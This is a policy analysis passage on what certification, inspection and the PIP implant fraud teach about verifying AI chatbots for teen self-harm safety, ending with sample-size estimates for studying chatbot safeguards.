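OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary international standard for how employers manage safety. It required certain procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate, so customers could tell from a certificate that a factory had a system for preventing injuries, but not whether it had few injuries.

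Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether certified sites were safer. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and tried to distinguish a selection effect, in which safer sites choose certification, from an effect of certification itself on safety.

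Sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites, and certification reduced them further. To estimate its effect, the researchers paired each certified site with a similar uncertified one and compared how their records changed over several years, as Toffel explained in BSI's *Prioritizing people*. If a certified site went from ten injuries a year to seven while its partner went from twelve to eleven, the estimated effect would be two fewer injuries a year, regardless of the gap at the start. By this method, certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent.

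This is the most encouraging result for paperwork-based certification, but matching can't remove every difference between companies. A company may seek a certificate in the same year it hires a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries anyway. Bureau Veritas, itself a certifier, says the certification records came from an association of certifiers, whose members benefit from a favourable answer. The records may still be accurate.

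Another matched study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001*, compared certified workplaces with 12,297 uncertified ones and found almost no effect. The risk of a severe accident was already 14 percent lower at the certified workplaces two years before they were certified, and it was 15 percent lower three years after. Either safer workplaces chose certification, or the workplaces improved before they were certified. If they improved while preparing for the audit, certification deserves some of the credit, but a study that measures change from the certification date would not capture that improvement.

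In both studies, certification attracted the safer workplaces, whereas privacy seals had attracted the less trustworthy websites. This may be because setting up a safety management system takes real work, most of which a well-run factory has already done, while a dubious website could get a seal with little effort.

### Random inspections by a government

The best evidence on workplace safety concerns government inspectors. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Because the choice was random, careful employers were no more likely than careless ones to be inspected.

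Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections led firms to cut jobs or close.

Levine and colleagues counted injuries using insurance claims rather than firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find that a firm's log is incomplete and make the firm keep a better one, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even when real injuries fall. Chatbot companies could have the same problem when they count conversations about self-harm. A better detector would flag more of these conversations, and teenagers might disclose more to a chatbot they trusted more, so a rising count could mean that the product had improved.

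The 9.4 percent reduction is smaller than the 20 percent reported for OHSAS 18001 but deserves more confidence, because random selection rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. The two figures come from different firms and measure injuries differently, so they don't show that certification works better than inspection. Levine also warned that the study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, in dangerous industries, in one state. And a public agency chose which firms to inspect, so a firm couldn't avoid inspection by not volunteering.

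Levine also explained in testimony how a useless voluntary scheme can appear to work. The federal government runs programs that recognise employers with good safety systems, but only employers with below-average injury rates may join. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a system that does nothing. Two years later, some will have below-average injury rates by luck, and only those can join. Members' injury rates will be low and will have fallen since they adopted the system, even though it prevented no injuries.

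Chatbot certificates could mislead people in the same way. If test scores depend partly on luck and a verifier certifies only the chatbots that score well, the certified group will look better than it is. The verifier should estimate the group's failure rate from a second test, using new conversations, not from the scores that earned the certificates.

### How PIP deceived its certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Its certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV Rheinland served as PIP's notified body, the private organisation that checks a medical device before the maker can sell it in Europe. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

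PIP had told TÜV that it filled the implants with an approved medical gel from the supplier NuSil, but from late 2002 it used an unapproved gel in many of them. TÜV kept renewing PIP's certificates until 2009. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

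PIP simply deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, and its staff hid the gel when they learned that auditors were coming. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) calls the fraud "particularly sophisticated" and says PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about the approved gel. TÜV also argues that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants.

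Yet PIP's documents still contained evidence of the fraud. PIP had erased its purchases of the wrong gel without inventing purchases of the approved NuSil gel to replace them. In 2004 it made about 20,000 implants but bought no NuSil gel, according to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. They could have found the mismatch by comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made, or by asking NuSil how much it had delivered.

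The case therefore also shows how paperwork can be useful, because a good auditor compares records that ought to agree. An auditor under Adam's Law, who has no right to test the chatbot, could still compare the number of accounts a company flagged for imminent risk with the number its staff reviewed and the number of alerts it sent. If a company had flagged 5,000 accounts and reviewed 40, the auditor could see the problem without a test account.

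Reported injuries gave little warning. Citing a report by the French health authorities, TÜV's lawyers told the court that about 0.04 percent of PIP's silicone implants were reported ruptured between 2002 and 2007, a rate no higher than other makers', and that reports rose only at the end of 2009. If the figures are right, a government that judged the certifier by reported injuries alone would have noticed nothing for about seven years. Suicide has many more possible causes than a ruptured implant, so a government that judged AI certifiers by suicides would take even longer to notice a problem.

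As a single case of deliberate fraud, this is evidence of what a particular kind of check can miss, but it can't show how often certifiers fail or how many injuries they prevent.

### Who pays when the certifier is wrong

French courts have disagreed about TÜV's liability for more than a decade. In 2013 a court in Toulon found TÜV liable to implant distributors and about 1,700 women. TÜV's lawyers had argued that it only had to inspect the manufacturing process, while the other side said it could have made unannounced visits or tested samples (Medical Xpress, 2013). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015.

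The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017, in a related German case, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the maker's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to do whatever was necessary to find out. The French supreme court applied that rule in 2018 and sent the French case back for a new hearing.

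In February 2021 the Aix court contradicted its earlier ruling when it decided a second group of claims. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected 6,205 others because their documents didn't show they had the model TÜV had certified. That May, a Paris court also held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

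TÜV argued that it had no duty to search for fraud because it had seen no warning signs. The Cour de cassation disagreed in May 2023, because the auditors had checked the purchasing department and the missing purchases were themselves the warning sign. The court upheld the finding that TÜV had been negligent, but set aside most of the rest of the Aix judgment, which had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud started. It sent the remaining questions, including compensation, to an appeal court in Lyon.

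Criminal courts had meanwhile found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud. The two findings are compatible, since TÜV could have been both deceived and careless.

Liability could make AI verifiers stricter. In the earlier example, a verifier with ten clients and a 5 percent chance of being caught could expect to earn more by passing a dangerous chatbot than by failing it. The Aix awards would have come to about €40 million. If being caught also meant a $40 million bill, the 5 percent chance would add $2 million to the expected cost of passing the chatbot, and failing it would pay better.

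But a small verifier can't pay $40 million. It would go bankrupt, so liability would threaten it with little more than the loss of its business unless the law required it to carry insurance. The courts are also slow. Thirteen years after the fraud came to light, the women in the Aix case still had no final award. Making verifiers liable only when warning signs were evident, as in France, seems a fair compromise. It would not punish a verifier for every harm it failed to predict, but it would give the verifier a reason to read its own files carefully. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes.

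### Europe's new rules, and the plan to loosen them

After the scandal, Europe replaced its rules on medical devices with a stricter Medical Device Regulation. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning and test samples of their products, the two checks that TÜV said had not been its job. Certificates last at most five years, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*.

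In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax these rules. Certificates would generally have no expiry date, and notified bodies would do more audits remotely. They would make unannounced visits only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, says notified bodies could then concentrate on manufacturers whose products or past conduct suggest a risk. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* says the existing checks created work "without obvious safety gains".

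The certifiers object to the plan to allow surprise visits only for cause. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of TÜV companies, warns that many defects would come to light only after somebody became suspicious or patients had already been harmed. The association has a financial interest, and its statement also says that the plan threatens notified bodies' income. But the PIP case supports its argument. Such a rule works only if someone recognises the cause, and the auditors didn't notice that there was cause for a surprise visit in 2004.

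The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband complained that there would still be fewer independent checks. AI laws could face similar pressure as time passes after the deaths that prompted them. So a legislature that wants to keep unannounced tests of chatbots might collect evidence of their value from the start.

### What a study of chatbots would need

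A study of chatbot verification would first need a comparison group. Comparing volunteers with companies that stayed away would repeat the selection problem in the OHSAS research. Adam's Law will create a better comparison by accident, because companies with at least $500 million in revenue need audits from 2029 and smaller ones not until 2032. Researchers could measure how failure rates changed in each group, much as Viswanathan and colleagues compared injury records. Large and small companies differ in many ways, so researchers should start measuring well before 2029 to see whether failure rates in the two groups were already changing differently.

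Better still, a state could follow Cal/OSHA and choose half the operators at random for an extra unannounced behavioural test, then have a separate team measure every operator's failure rate six months later. The number of operators would limit what the study could detect, however many teenagers used their products, because all of a chatbot's users are exposed to the same faults. If 40 operators took part and their failure rates typically varied by five percentage points around the average, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 4.4 points between the two halves, such as 10.6 percent in the half given the extra test and 15 percent in the other.

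A company can test a particular safeguard, such as a new crisis message, by randomly choosing which users receive it. If a fault is already known to be dangerous, such as supplying information about suicide methods, the company should fix it for everybody immediately rather than withhold the fix from some users for a test.

The study would also need to measure a harm that someone outside the company counts. Lam and colleagues could use Medicare records because they show both which hospital treated a patient and whether the patient died. No comparable record connects chatbot accounts with deaths or hospital visits. To make that connection, researchers would need consent and a trusted body to match accounts to health records without showing either side the other's data. Teenagers who gave a false name or age would be missing from the matched data.

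### How many teenagers it would take

The required number of users depends mainly on how rare the harm is and how much the safeguard reduces it. For two equal groups, a standard approximation for the number in each is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share of users harmed without the safeguard and p₂ the share harmed with it. The 7.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none.

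If one teenage user in 10,000 would die by suicide in a year, roughly the rate for older American teenagers, and the safeguard prevents a fifth of those deaths, the formula gives about 3.5 million users in each group. About 353 users would die by suicide in the group without the safeguard and 282 in the group with it. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by about 25 deaths, so it would be unlikely to produce a gap of 71.

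A reduction of a fifth is optimistic, because a safer chatbot can prevent only deaths in which a chatbot played a part. If the safeguard prevented one death in 20, each group would need about 61 million users, far more than the number of teenagers in the United States. The table applies the same formula to more common outcomes. The rate for hospital treatment is an assumption, and the rate for suicidal thoughts matches the 2023 survey of American high school students.

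| Outcome within a year | Share of users affected | Users per group to detect a 20% reduction | Users per group to detect a 5% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 61 million |
| Hospital treatment for self-harm | 1 in 200 | 70,000 | 1.2 million |
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 1 in 5 | 1,400 | 25,000 |

Most teenagers don't use chatbots for emotional support, so including all of them in a trial would hide an effect on those who do. If a safeguard prevented a fifth of deaths among the one in eight who do, and none among the rest, the overall reduction would be only 2.5 percent, and each group would need about 250 million users to detect it. A trial that enrolled only teenagers who had talked to the chatbot about distress would need far fewer users. If one in 1,000 of them would otherwise die within a year, about 350,000 per group would be enough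 to detect a reduction of a fifth. Several big companies could run a study that large together over a few years.

Hospital treatment for self-harm is probably the best outcome to measure in place of deaths. It is serious, hospitals record it independently of the company, and a single large operator could carry out a study of it. This measure would miss the many young people who never seek treatment, and it would make a chatbot look worse if it persuaded more of them to go to hospital. Researchers could check for this with a confidential survey asking users in both groups whether they had harmed themselves.

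Surveys of suicidal thoughts need far fewer people, but their results depend on who answers, and a safeguard might prevent deaths without changing how often teenagers think about suicide. Tracking contact with a crisis line or a trusted adult would show more quickly whether a chatbot's referrals work. The failure rate in test conversations is the easiest measure to obtain, and the only one available to a verifier before a product's release. A large study of hospital treatment could show whether chatbots with lower failure rates lead to fewer injuries among teenagers. Until someone runs one, a pass mark will rest mainly on clinicians' judgement.
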